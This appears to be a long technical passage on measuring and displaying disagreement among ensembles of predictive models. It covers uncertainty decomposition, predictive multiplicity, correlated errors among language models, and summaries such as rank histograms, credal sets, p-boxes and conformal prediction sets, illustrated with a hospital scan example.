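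The result also depends on which models the ensemble includes. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) gives the extreme case in which every candidate model is certain of some class. The average entropy is then zero, so all the uncertainty counts as lack of knowledge, even for a coin toss.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) makes the objection more general. People want to know how much uncertainty would remain after unlimited further data, but the two terms only estimate how much would remain and how much would be removed, and these estimates can be badly wrong. The paper proposes instead to define uncertainty by the decision at hand, as the loss a decision-maker expects from the action that looks best. Under this definition, squared loss leads to variance and logarithmic loss to entropy, so people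 facing different decisions may properly use different measures.

Defenders of the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty blame the formulas used to measure them. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, quote a reply by Sale and colleagues that the alleged failures are "better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes using the variance for each class instead of entropy. This fixes one fault that Wimmer and colleagues found, which is that the entropy formula can give different amounts of disagreement for probabilities that are equally spread out. If the plausible probabilities run evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, the formula gives 0.04 bits of disagreement, but if they run from 0.45 to 0.85, it gives 0.08. The variance is the same in both cases.

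*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* goes further and gives the variance split too much credit, saying that it avoids every fault on the list, including the one about ignorance. Variance also scores conflict above ignorance, since the learner who knows nothing has a variance of 0.083 and the learner torn between 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.25.

*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) replaces each member's divergence from the mean with the average divergence between pairs of members. This gives disagreement even more weight, because the divergence becomes infinite when one member assigns zero probability to a class and another assigns it a positive probability.

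Alamri and colleagues take a position between the two views. They show that the entropy and variance splits both follow from one formula, given a choice of how to penalise wrong predictions. The formula also contains a third term, the mismatch between the models and reality, which nobody can calculate from the predictions alone.

Despite these objections, the disagreement term does measure how far the members' predictions differ, and a display can safely label it that way. Labelling it "what the models don't know" would overstate what it measures.

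### Ambiguity and discrepancy

A regulator reviewing a model before its release wants to know how many people would get a different result from another model that is just as good. Such conflicts between equally good models are called predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) introduced two ways to measure it over a whole dataset.

Measuring disagreement starts with a baseline model $h_0$, normally the most accurate one available, and a tolerance $\epsilon$, such as one percentage point. The Rashomon set $S_\epsilon$ contains every model of the same kind whose error rate is at most $\epsilon$ above the baseline's. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime.

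Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one model in the set contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases that would change if the baseline were swapped for a single model from the set. For $n$ cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h \in S_\epsilon}\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S_\epsilon}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)],$$

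where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if not. Ambiguity lets a different rival contradict the baseline on each case, while discrepancy requires one rival to do all the contradicting.

Marx and colleagues illustrate this with 100 cases and two yes-or-no features, which could be two symptoms. The correct answer is yes when exactly one symptom is present. No linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, can get more than 75 of the cases right. Four different ones reach 75:

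| Symptoms present | Cases | Correct answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | no | no | no | no | **yes** |
| Second only | 25 | yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| First only | 25 | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| Both | 25 | no | **yes** | no | no | no |

Each classifier is wrong (in bold) about a different group of 25 cases. Any two of them differ on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. Whichever classifier is the baseline, at least one of the other three differs from it on each case, so ambiguity is 100%. Better testing could not identify a best classifier, because all four are equally accurate. A majority vote, however, would be right 3 to 1 in every row, so combining the models here removes all the errors as well as the arbitrary choice of one model.

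Accuracy limits discrepancy because when two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. Discrepancy therefore can't exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance. In the example, that limit is 2 × 25% = 50%, and the four classifiers reach it.

Comparing only yes-or-no predictions can miss large differences in predicted risk. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) shows two models of similar quality that give everyone the same yes-or-no answer, yet one puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. The paper calculates the range of risks that models of nearly equal quality can assign to each person. It also redefines ambiguity and discrepancy to count changes in predicted risk above a chosen size.

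With a tolerance of 1% and a minimum change of 20 percentage points, ambiguity was 35.3% on a breast-cancer dataset and 95.8% on a sleep-apnoea dataset, while discrepancy was only 3.6% and 1.2%, respectively. For almost every sleep-apnoea patient, some model that performed about as well would have given a risk at least 20 points different, but switching to any one of these models would have changed the risk by that much for at most about one patient in eighty.

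### How common the conflicts are

Marx and colleagues looked for conflicting predictions in eight US datasets on rearrest, reoffending and failure to appear in court. For each person, they searched for the most accurate linear classifier that reversed the baseline model's prediction, then checked whether its accuracy was within one percentage point of the baseline's. Ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction was reversed by at least one classifier within that margin, ranged from 4% to 53%. For rearrest among people scored by COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in US courts, ambiguity was 44%. Discrepancy, the largest share of predictions reversed by any single classifier within the margin, was 17%. For violent rearrest, models within the margin gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people.

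Training a batch of models and counting their conflicting predictions is easier, but it misses many conflicts. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 classifiers on the COMPAS rearrest data by a standard method, they measured ambiguity at 10% instead of 44% and discrepancy at 7% instead of 17%.

Lockfisch and colleagues used such a batch for medical images, training 1,500 neural networks on abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. In the main experiment, they trained 50 copies of each of four network designs on each dataset. Copies of the same design differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of test cases on which the 50 copies were not unanimous ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds.

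Whether all those copies were equally good depends on the statistical test. Lockfisch and colleagues compared confidence intervals for accuracy and could distinguish only two of the 1,000 copies in the main experiment from the best copy of the same design. A stricter test, which checks whether two models err on the same images, distinguished the best copy of one design from 88% of the others on the CT test scans. The ultrasound test set, where conflicts were most common, had only 156 images, too few to distinguish most copies.

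Small ensembles made most results less arbitrary. Lockfisch and colleagues let an ensemble answer only when its members were unanimous, and otherwise referred the case to a human expert. They then compared pairs of ensembles, as they had compared pairs of single models. For one design on retinal scans, the share of stable predictions rose from 94.0% with single models to 96.2% with ensembles of ten. Most other combinations of design and dataset improved too, but two designs became less stable on breast ultrasounds. One of them fell from 90.0% to 87.9%. More than 99% of blood-cell predictions were already stable.

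The improvement leaves experts with more cases to read, and a unanimous answer can still be wrong. The finding nonetheless supports combining models, provided that the ensemble can report a lack of consensus instead of always giving an answer.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less disagreement in Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk-assessment system called RisCanvi since 2009. They assembled records of 17,500 releases and built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across demographic groups. When tested on 1,881 people released in 2019, two models agreed on 91% of people on average, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. The models weighted the features very differently but tended to make the same mistakes, and they disagreed mostly about people close to the threshold.

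Singh and Castillo contrast this with the severe conflicts reported for COMPAS. They suggest that their extra requirements helped reduce disagreement, since every model had to treat groups similarly and lower a prisoner's predicted risk for progress in rehabilitation. But the gap between the two results is smaller than it looks, because if all 78 models agree about 70% of people, the choice of model still matters for the other 30%. The 30% also comes from a batch of trained models, and a full search like the one that found 44% for COMPAS could well find more.

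### Telling the people affected

Marx and colleagues argue that developers should report ambiguity and discrepancy as routinely as error rates. They also argue that people whose result depends on which model an institution picked should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result. A rejected loan applicant who learns that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan has grounds for appeal that the lender's overall error rate does not provide.

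In medicine, the argument rests on consent. Lockfisch and colleagues cite the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who hold that an isolated arbitrary decision is wrong only when some other right makes arbitrariness matter. Patients arguably have such rights, to informed consent and to consistent, evidence-based treatment. A patient can't meaningfully consent to a diagnosis without knowing that another random seed would have reversed it. Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge that how far these rights extend is a question for ethicists and lawyers.

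Disclosure helps only people who can act on it. Singh and Castillo point out that prisoners usually can't see the scoring rule and lack the resources to challenge it, and that under EU law a person who alleges discrimination must produce the initial evidence. They would rather the institution automatically gave prisoners the benefit of the doubt.

A warning can also become too broad to be useful. Ambiguity grows with the tolerance, and with an ambiguity of 95.8%, nearly every sleep-apnoea patient would receive the same notice. Patients would learn more from being told how many of the models the hospital ran gave a different answer, and how different it was. For the scan, the hospital would tell the patient that a benign diagnosis was more likely according to three models, while two put the chance of cancer at 80% or more.

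## When the spread can be trusted

The number of models that favor each diagnosis depends on which models the hospital happens to run, so it doesn't give the odds of cancer. A patient who hears that three models indicate a benign lesion and two indicate cancer may well think it does. If the hospital adds two near-copies of M4, trained on the same data with new seeds, and both give this scan the same probabilities as M4, the count becomes 4 to 3 in favor of cancer. The mean probability of cancer rises from 0.37 to 0.52 and the median from 0.05 to 0.80, although there is no new information about the patient.

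The original count may have the same flaw. M1 and M2 gave identical probabilities, and if they are one product sold under two names, the vote is really a 2–2 tie.

Commercial models from different companies can make nearly identical errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

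### Ensembles of convenience

Pollsters can generalise from a sample of voters because they know how people came to be in it, but nobody draws models at random from all the plausible ones. Higgins and colleagues use "ensemble of convenience" for forecasts gathered from groups that made them for their own various purposes. The groups can instead agree on a design, as in the ENSEMBLES project, where seven seasonal forecasting models each ran nine simulations from slightly different starting conditions. A chart of every run would show 63 lines from only seven models.

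A spread assembled this way may be too narrow because the members share data, methods and blind spots. Most COVID-19 models forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising, so the whole spread tended to be too low. The spread may also be too wide if some members are faulty or react badly to a glitch in the data, as they did to Ohio's backlog of deaths. It is arbitrary where it depends on how many copies of one model someone included.

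### The effective number of members

A short formula estimates how much information an ensemble loses when its members err together. Suppose that the errors of $n$ members each have variance $\sigma^2$ and that every pair has correlation $r$. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each equal to $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean's error:

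$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r].$$

With independent errors it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The mean of the $n$ members is therefore only as accurate as the mean of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. For 16 models with an average correlation of 0.5, that is 16 / 8.5, or about 1.9.

| Average correlation | 4 members | 16 members | 100 members | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
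| 0 | 4 | 16 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Four members whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth more than a hundred with a correlation of 0.5. The formula is a rough guide because it gives an exact ratio of variances only when all the members' errors have the same variance, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out.

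Errors that ensemble members share harm the average as much as they harm a display of the full spread. If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two members have correlation $r$, the variance of the mean's error cannot fall below $r\sigma^2$, no matter how many members are added. At a correlation of 0.5, that is half the variance of a single member's error. A misleading spread is therefore not a reason to return to showing only the mean.

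The average correlation between models' errors also does not determine how often all the models are wrong at once. When they are, no display of their predictions can include the right answer, and no vote can select it. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the correlation between the errors of any two is zero. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong in one case in eight. If the number of wrong models is always odd (one or three, with the four possible patterns equally likely), all three are wrong in one case in four. If the number is always even (zero or two, again with the four patterns equally likely), all three are never wrong together.

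Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models are wrong together. Among 67 language models from 21 providers, all were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). That was about two and a half times the rate a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations, although the estimate rests on only those 17 problems.

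### Language models that share mistakes

Language models are an obvious source of members because anyone can ask several companies' products the same question, but they are unusually prone to making the same errors. In a study by Kim and colleagues, when two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

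*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. The adjustment matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Even after this adjustment, more capable models made more similar mistakes, so newer models do not necessarily make a more varied ensemble.

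Correlated errors make majority votes less accurate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers on 1,000 pairs with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, about as often as the best single model (71.8%). The predicted figure for independent models with the same individual error rates was 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

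*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model, answering 84.3% of questions correctly compared with 90.5%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so a full display would nearly always have included it, but readers could not have identified it from the vote count.

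Numerical answers have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models' rough estimates of quantities on four data sets. Averaging 14 or 15 models would have cut the typical bias almost fourfold if their biases had been independent, but on three of the data sets it barely reduced the bias.

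Choosing models from different families, meaning different developers or product lines, makes their errors only somewhat more independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where 21 combinations of model and prompt checked product data for an online shop, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The 21 combinations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, though the panel outperformed each of its members. Kohli found a smaller gap, with correlations of 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies.

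Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity to measure how often two models accept the same false claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but these pairs still accepted 8.9% of false claims together, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The rate of joint error depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation, and error rates varied a great deal from pair to pair.

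### Sixteen models and fewer than two voices

All these studies score errors against a correct answer, but *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) examines a task that has none. A psychotherapist wrote 15 fictional cases in Spanish, covering depression, trauma, substance abuse and relationship conflict. Sixteen models from ten families, including Claude, Gemini, GPT, Llama, Mistral, Grok and DeepSeek models, each interpreted every case 30 times. For each interpretation, the researchers asked the model to choose a therapeutic framework from a list of ten and write 600 to 800 words in the voice of an experienced supervisor. After they removed missing and garbled outputs, 7,082 texts remained.

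Software converted each text into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning, and compared the lists to give every pair of texts a similarity, with 1 for identical texts. The researchers then calculated the Vendi score, which turns a table of similarities into an effective number of distinct texts. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of the table divided by $n$, so that they add up to 1, the score is

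$$\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right).$$

The score ranges from 1 for sixteen identical texts to 16 for sixteen texts with nothing in common. Texts from sixteen different models scored 1.69 on average and never more than 1.91. Sixteen texts from a single model, run repeatedly on the same case, scored 1.43. Using sixteen models instead of one therefore added the equivalent of about a quarter of a distinct text. The true gain may be somewhat larger, because the single model's runs listed the frameworks in different orders, which also adds variety.

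The 1.69 measures how similar the texts are, not how much error the models share, although it is close to the 1.9 from the correlation formula. The software will rate texts about one patient, in one language and with one prescribed layout, as similar even if they recommend different things. Sixteen texts with a similarity of 0.9 between every pair, roughly the average here, would score 1.76. The comparison with a single model is more informative than the score itself, because both figures come from the same task and software.

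Whether a model stands out depends on which models it is compared with. GPT-4o's text was the furthest from the others in 67% of runs in an earlier exercise with three models, but in only 20% of runs with sixteen, even though GPT-4o itself had not changed. Vega-Barbas and colleagues recommend that an interface that points out a model whose output differs should also show which models it differs from.

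The models also differed no more on the seven cases written to allow several interpretations than on the rest. Either the score doesn't measure that kind of openness, or the cases were less open than their author intended, which is possible because nobody had independently checked the labels.

### Whether disagreement tracks error

A spread can be the wrong width and still be useful if it is wider on the cases where the models are more likely to be wrong. Hospital staff could then send those cases to a specialist. Spreads often are wider on such cases. Kohli's nine models were right on 90.9% of the pairs where they were unanimous and on 63.1% of the others, so disagreement was a useful warning, but unanimity was weaker evidence than it looked. The models were wrong on 9.1% of the unanimous pairs, whereas nine independent models would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time when they all agreed.

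How well disagreement warns of a wrong answer depends on the models. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured disagreement by the probability that a second, more accurate language model gave to the first model's answer. On general-knowledge questions, the chance that a wrong answer looked more suspect than a right one ranged from 56% to 90% across pairs of models, where 50% is no better than guessing.

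Asking one model the same question many times is a poor substitute for asking a second model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. For more than three quarters of the graduate-level science questions, the largest model gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

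Disagreement can even fall as errors rise. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three copies of a network that predicts what a simulated robot will see next as it pushes a T-shaped block. In familiar conditions, disagreement between the copies was a fair guide to errors in the block's predicted position one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (1 means that the two put the cases in the same order, and 0 means no relation). By the fifteenth step, the correlation was 0.22, and a robot that plans ahead relies on those later steps.

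When the researchers then made the simulated floor slippery, so that the block kept sliding after a push, errors grew to 2.79 times their usual size while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

None of the copies used the block's earlier motion. When the researchers removed every trace of it from the input, the errors changed by a few per cent at most. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied set of such networks would not help, because none of them would represent the thing that had changed. Their three copies had far less training than the published network they imitated, but that network did not use the motion either. The gap between the latest prediction and what then happened did change, doubling on the slippery floor.

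In the El Niño experiments by McAfee and Barnes, by contrast, disagreement rose along with the errors when the simulated climate warmed. One likely reason is that warming changes the inputs, whereas a slippery floor looks like any other floor. Similarly, M1 to M5 might well disagree if a new scanner produced unusual images, but they might all agree when a new disease looks exactly like a familiar infection.

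### Whether disagreement tracks human ambiguity

Models can also agree on cases that divide people. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight image classifiers and compared their answers with people's labels. They used 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 50 people, and 3,572 images of faces, each labelled for expression by up to ten people. On 50.4% of the photographs and 33.5% of the faces, all eight models agreed but the people did not. The rank correlation between model disagreement and human disagreement was 0.32 for the photographs and 0.42 for the faces.

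The 50.4% is less serious than it sounds, because one dissenter among 50 people was enough to count them as divided. For all but 8 of those 5,044 photographs, most of the models chose the right label. The faces are more worrying, because the models' majority label was wrong on 103 of the 1,195 on which the models agreed and people did not. Training helps explain the mismatch. Each training image came with a single label, so the models could not learn which images people disagree about.

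On questions of interpretation, models can agree with one another more than with people. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three language models classify what had gone wrong for students in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human reference classifications. Displaying all three models' answers would have shown a consensus that the human experts did not share.

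### The rank histogram

Weather forecasters have a standard check on whether a spread of numerical forecasts has the right width. They sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and see where the outcome falls. Ten forecasts leave eleven slots for it: one below the lowest, nine between neighbours and one above the highest. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, explains that in a perfect ensemble the outcome is interchangeable with the forecasts, as if drawn from the same source, so it is equally likely to land in each slot.

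Even with a perfect ensemble of ten members, 2 outcomes in 11, or 18%, fall outside the displayed range. For $n$ members the share is $2/(n+1)$, which is one in three for five members. A perfect ensemble needs 39 members for its range to contain 95% of outcomes. If a hospital manager treats the highest of ten forecasts as the worst case, the outcome will exceed it one time in eleven with a perfect ensemble, and more often with a typical one.

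The rank histogram counts how often past outcomes fell in each slot. A perfect ensemble would produce a flat histogram. A U shape means that too many outcomes fell at or beyond the ends, usually because the spread is too narrow. A dome means that the spread is too wide, and a slope means that the forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

According to the abstract of *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, an unreliable ensemble can produce a flat histogram, and a U shape can have causes other than a narrow spread. If a spread is too wide in quiet weeks and too narrow in volatile ones, the dome and the U can cancel out and leave a flat histogram. Forecasts that are too high in summer and too low in winter can produce a U even if the spread is right.

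*Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) likewise argues that neither rank histograms nor the usual comparison of average spread with average error is enough to establish reliability. A partial remedy, used in the weather-forecasting paper *Xaurora* (2026), is to group past forecasts by the size of their spread and compare spread with error in each group. If groups with twice the spread also have about twice the error, a wide spread in a new forecast is a sign that its error is likely to be larger.

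Members from different teams are rarely interchangeable, since some are regularly better than others, so the 2 in 11 is a benchmark for them, not a prediction. The check also needs a long record of outcomes, which doesn't exist when an ensemble forecasts something new, such as the first months of an epidemic.

### What to show beside the predictions

A full display should list each member's developer, base model, training data and version. It should also group related models, so that M4 and its two near-copies appear as three runs of one model rather than three separate predictions of cancer. The copies are still useful because they show how much the result depends on the seed.

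Grouping models by their past errors works better than grouping them by company, provided there are enough errors to compare. In Kohli's panel, the most similar pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven companies lowered the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best models failed on the same difficult items. With only a few dozen past outcomes, estimates of correlation will be unreliable, much like the weights in the study by Higgins and colleagues, so it is safer to group models by their known origins.

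Vote shares need labels that show what they count. "Three of five models" is accurate, but readers may mistake "60% benign" for the patient's chances. When an ensemble has few members, its vote share isn't a probability even if the members are perfect. The outcome exceeds all ten members of a perfect ensemble one time in eleven, so an event can happen even when none of the ten members predicts it.

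A hospital with enough past cases can show how often a given vote was right instead of the share of models that agreed. For example, it could report the percentage of scans with a 3–2 vote for benign that were benign. For Kohli's nine models, a reader would learn far more from "right 91% of the time when unanimous" than from "9 out of 9". These percentages stay reliable only while new cases resemble the old ones, so staff need to keep comparing recent predictions with what happened.

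Even when nobody knows the right answers yet, contradictions can expose some errors that models share. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models both a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, both have accepted the false one. The number of such cases is a minimum for the errors they share, because it misses every case in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. On a display, those cases look the same as two models agreeing on the truth.

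## Summaries that keep the disagreement

A hospital that doesn't want to show doctors five rows of probabilities can still tell them more than "benign". It can use one of several kinds of summary, which keep different information about how the models disagree.

### Lists, ranges and credal sets

The simplest summary that keeps the disagreement is a list of every class that at least one model ranks first. For the scan, the list is "benign, cancer". It misses the right diagnosis only when every model ranks a wrong one first. The list leaves out the vote count and the probabilities, and it also leaves out infection, although three of the five models give it a probability of 40% or more. Adding models can lengthen the list but never shorten it, so a large ensemble with a few poor models may list every class.

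Reporting the lowest and highest probability for each class shows infection as a possibility again: benign 5–55%, cancer 5–90%, infection 5–45%. Every weighted average of the models falls inside these ranges. But the ranges don't show how the probabilities of different classes are linked. For example, benign 5%, cancer 50% and infection 45% fit the ranges and add up to 100%, but no weighted average of the five models could produce them. Only M4 puts benign as low as 5%, so the average would have to put all its weight on M4, which puts cancer at 90%.

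A credal set keeps the disagreement among an ensemble's members. It is the set of probability distributions that someone treats as possible, which for an ensemble usually means the members' predictions and all their weighted averages. It is easy to calculate with. To find the highest and lowest expected cost of a treatment, for instance, someone needs to check only the members' predictions, because an average can't lie outside the values that go into it.

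A credal set does not depend on how many members support a prediction. Adding two exact copies of M4 would tip the vote to cancer but leave the credal set unchanged. This protects against duplicates, but it also means that one broken model enlarges the set as much as twenty sound ones would. The set is not guaranteed to contain the correct probabilities, since all the members may err in the same direction.

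Rewarding people for reporting such sets honestly is also hard. A scoring rule can give ordinary forecasters their best expected score when they are honest, but earlier work showed that no fixed rule does this for a set of beliefs. To get around this, *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proposes that decision-makers first tell the forecaster how they will turn the set into a decision, for example by averaging it or preparing for the worst case. The scoring rule then includes a random choice among such methods.

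### P-boxes

For a quantity, such as next week's hospital admissions, the counterpart of a range for each class is a p-box, short for probability box. Each member supplies its cumulative curve $F_i(x)$, the probability that the outcome will be $x$ or less. At every $x$, the p-box runs from the lowest of these probabilities to the highest:

$$\underline{F}(x) = \min_i F_i(x), \qquad \overline{F}(x) = \max_i F_i(x).$$

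For the two bell curves centred on 0 and 4, each with a variance of 1, the p-box gives a range of 2.3% to 97.7% for the chance of an outcome up to 2, and almost zero to 16% for the chance of an outcome above 5. The linear pool gave 8% for an outcome above 5 and quantile averaging gave 0.1%, so a planner who saw only one of those two figures would not know that one model put the chance at 16%.

The box uses cumulative curves because its edges are then valid forecasts themselves. A cumulative curve rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling, and so does the lowest or highest of several such curves. This doesn't work with the bell curves, because the area under a forecast's curve has to be 100%. The lower edge of the two bells encloses less than 5%, and the upper edge encloses about 195%. Planners also tend to ask whether a limit will be passed, such as whether admissions will exceed the number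 of beds, and they can read the chance of that directly from a cumulative curve.

The p-box contains every member's forecast, the linear pool and the quantile average, but it also contains many forecasts that no member made. A single bell curve centred on 2 fits inside this p-box, so readers can't tell whether the models form two groups or spread evenly from 0 to 4. The p-box can also hide agreement. Both models give a 16% chance of an outcome between 1 and 3, but readers could deduce from the p-box only that the chance was between 0% and 99.7%.

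### Conformal prediction sets

Unlike these summaries, conformal prediction comes with a guarantee about how often its output will contain the right answer, and it can be added to any model. Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *PCS-UQ*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction, which keeps some labelled cases out of training and uses them for calibration.

Suppose the hospital has 99 such scans with known diagnoses and wants sets that contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time:

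1. For each of the 99 scans, calculate a score that is high when the prediction was poor, such as 1 minus the probability of the correct class.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with $n$ calibration cases and a target of $1-\alpha$, it is the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
3. For a new scan, score each class as if it were correct, and keep every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

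If the threshold is 0.75, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.25. The mean prediction for the example scan is 0.35 benign, 0.37 cancer and 0.28 infection, so the set includes all three classes.

The guarantee assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, as if someone had shuffled them all together. The new scan's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the sorted scores, and its chance of being in the lowest 90 is 90%. In general, if $Y$ is the right answer and $C$ is the set,

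$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(Y \in C) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper limit also requires that no two scores tie. The formula holds even for a bad model, which simply produces larger sets.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all patients and doesn't hold for each kind of patient. If one patient in ten has cancer, sets that contain the right diagnosis for 45% of cancer patients and about 96% of everyone else would meet the 90% target. The guarantee also stops holding when new cases no longer resemble the old ones, for example after the hospital buys a new scanner.

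A conformal set can be wide even when the models agree. The calculation above started from the ensemble's mean, so five models that each gave 0.35, 0.37 and 0.28 would have produced the same three-class set. The set can also be narrow when the models disagree. If four models gave benign a probability of 1 and the fifth gave cancer a probability of 1, the mean for cancer would be 0.20, below the cut-off of 0.25, and the set would contain only benign.

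The hospital can keep the disagreement by calibrating each member separately and comparing the sets. If every member happened to have the same cut-off of 0.25, M1, M2 and M3 would each give "benign or infection", while M4 and M5 would each give "cancer". Combining the sets can lower the guarantee. A list of every class that appears in any of five 90% sets still contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. If the list includes only classes that appear in at least three of the five, the guarantee falls to 83%, because the sets miss the right answer 0.5 times per case on average, so three or more can miss it in at most one case in six. If it includes only classes that appear in all five, the guarantee is 50%.

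### Intervals from models that pass an accuracy check

One poor model can distort a range that runs from the lowest prediction to the highest. Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, recommend testing the models on held-out data first and building the interval only from those that do well. They compare this to combining the opinions of good doctors. The models kept might be the top few per cent, or all those within a small margin of the best. If the models predict a number, the interval can then run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the remaining predictions.

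Agarwal and colleagues add a calibration step. They train several algorithms, keep the most accurate ones, and retrain them on 1,000 bootstrap samples, which are datasets made by drawing cases at random from the original, allowing repeats. For each case, they take the median prediction and a low and a high percentile. To calibrate the interval between those percentiles, they multiply the distances from the median to both ends by one number, chosen so that 90% of known outcomes fall inside. If the median is 10, the ends are 8 and 16, and the multiplier is 1.5, the interval becomes 7 to 19.

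Multiplying the interval widths keeps some of the disagreement, because cases on which the models differ more get wider intervals. Conformal methods often add the same amount to every interval instead. On Miami house prices, adding a constant left the prices of too many houses above 2,850 square feet outside their intervals, and multiplying didn't. Across 17 datasets, the method reached its 90% coverage target with intervals 10–20% narrower on average than two standard conformal methods and 5% narrower than a third. However, multiplying can't widen an interval where the models agree exactly, even if they are all wrong.

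These results are little help in judging disagreement between different kinds of model, because all the spread in the tests came from resampling the training data. Agarwal and colleagues kept only the best algorithm for each dataset, since adding weaker ones widened the intervals. The classification version averages the members' predictions before calibrating, so it can hide disagreement among them, as any conformal set built on a mean can. The formal guarantee applies to a modified version that calibrates on separate data.

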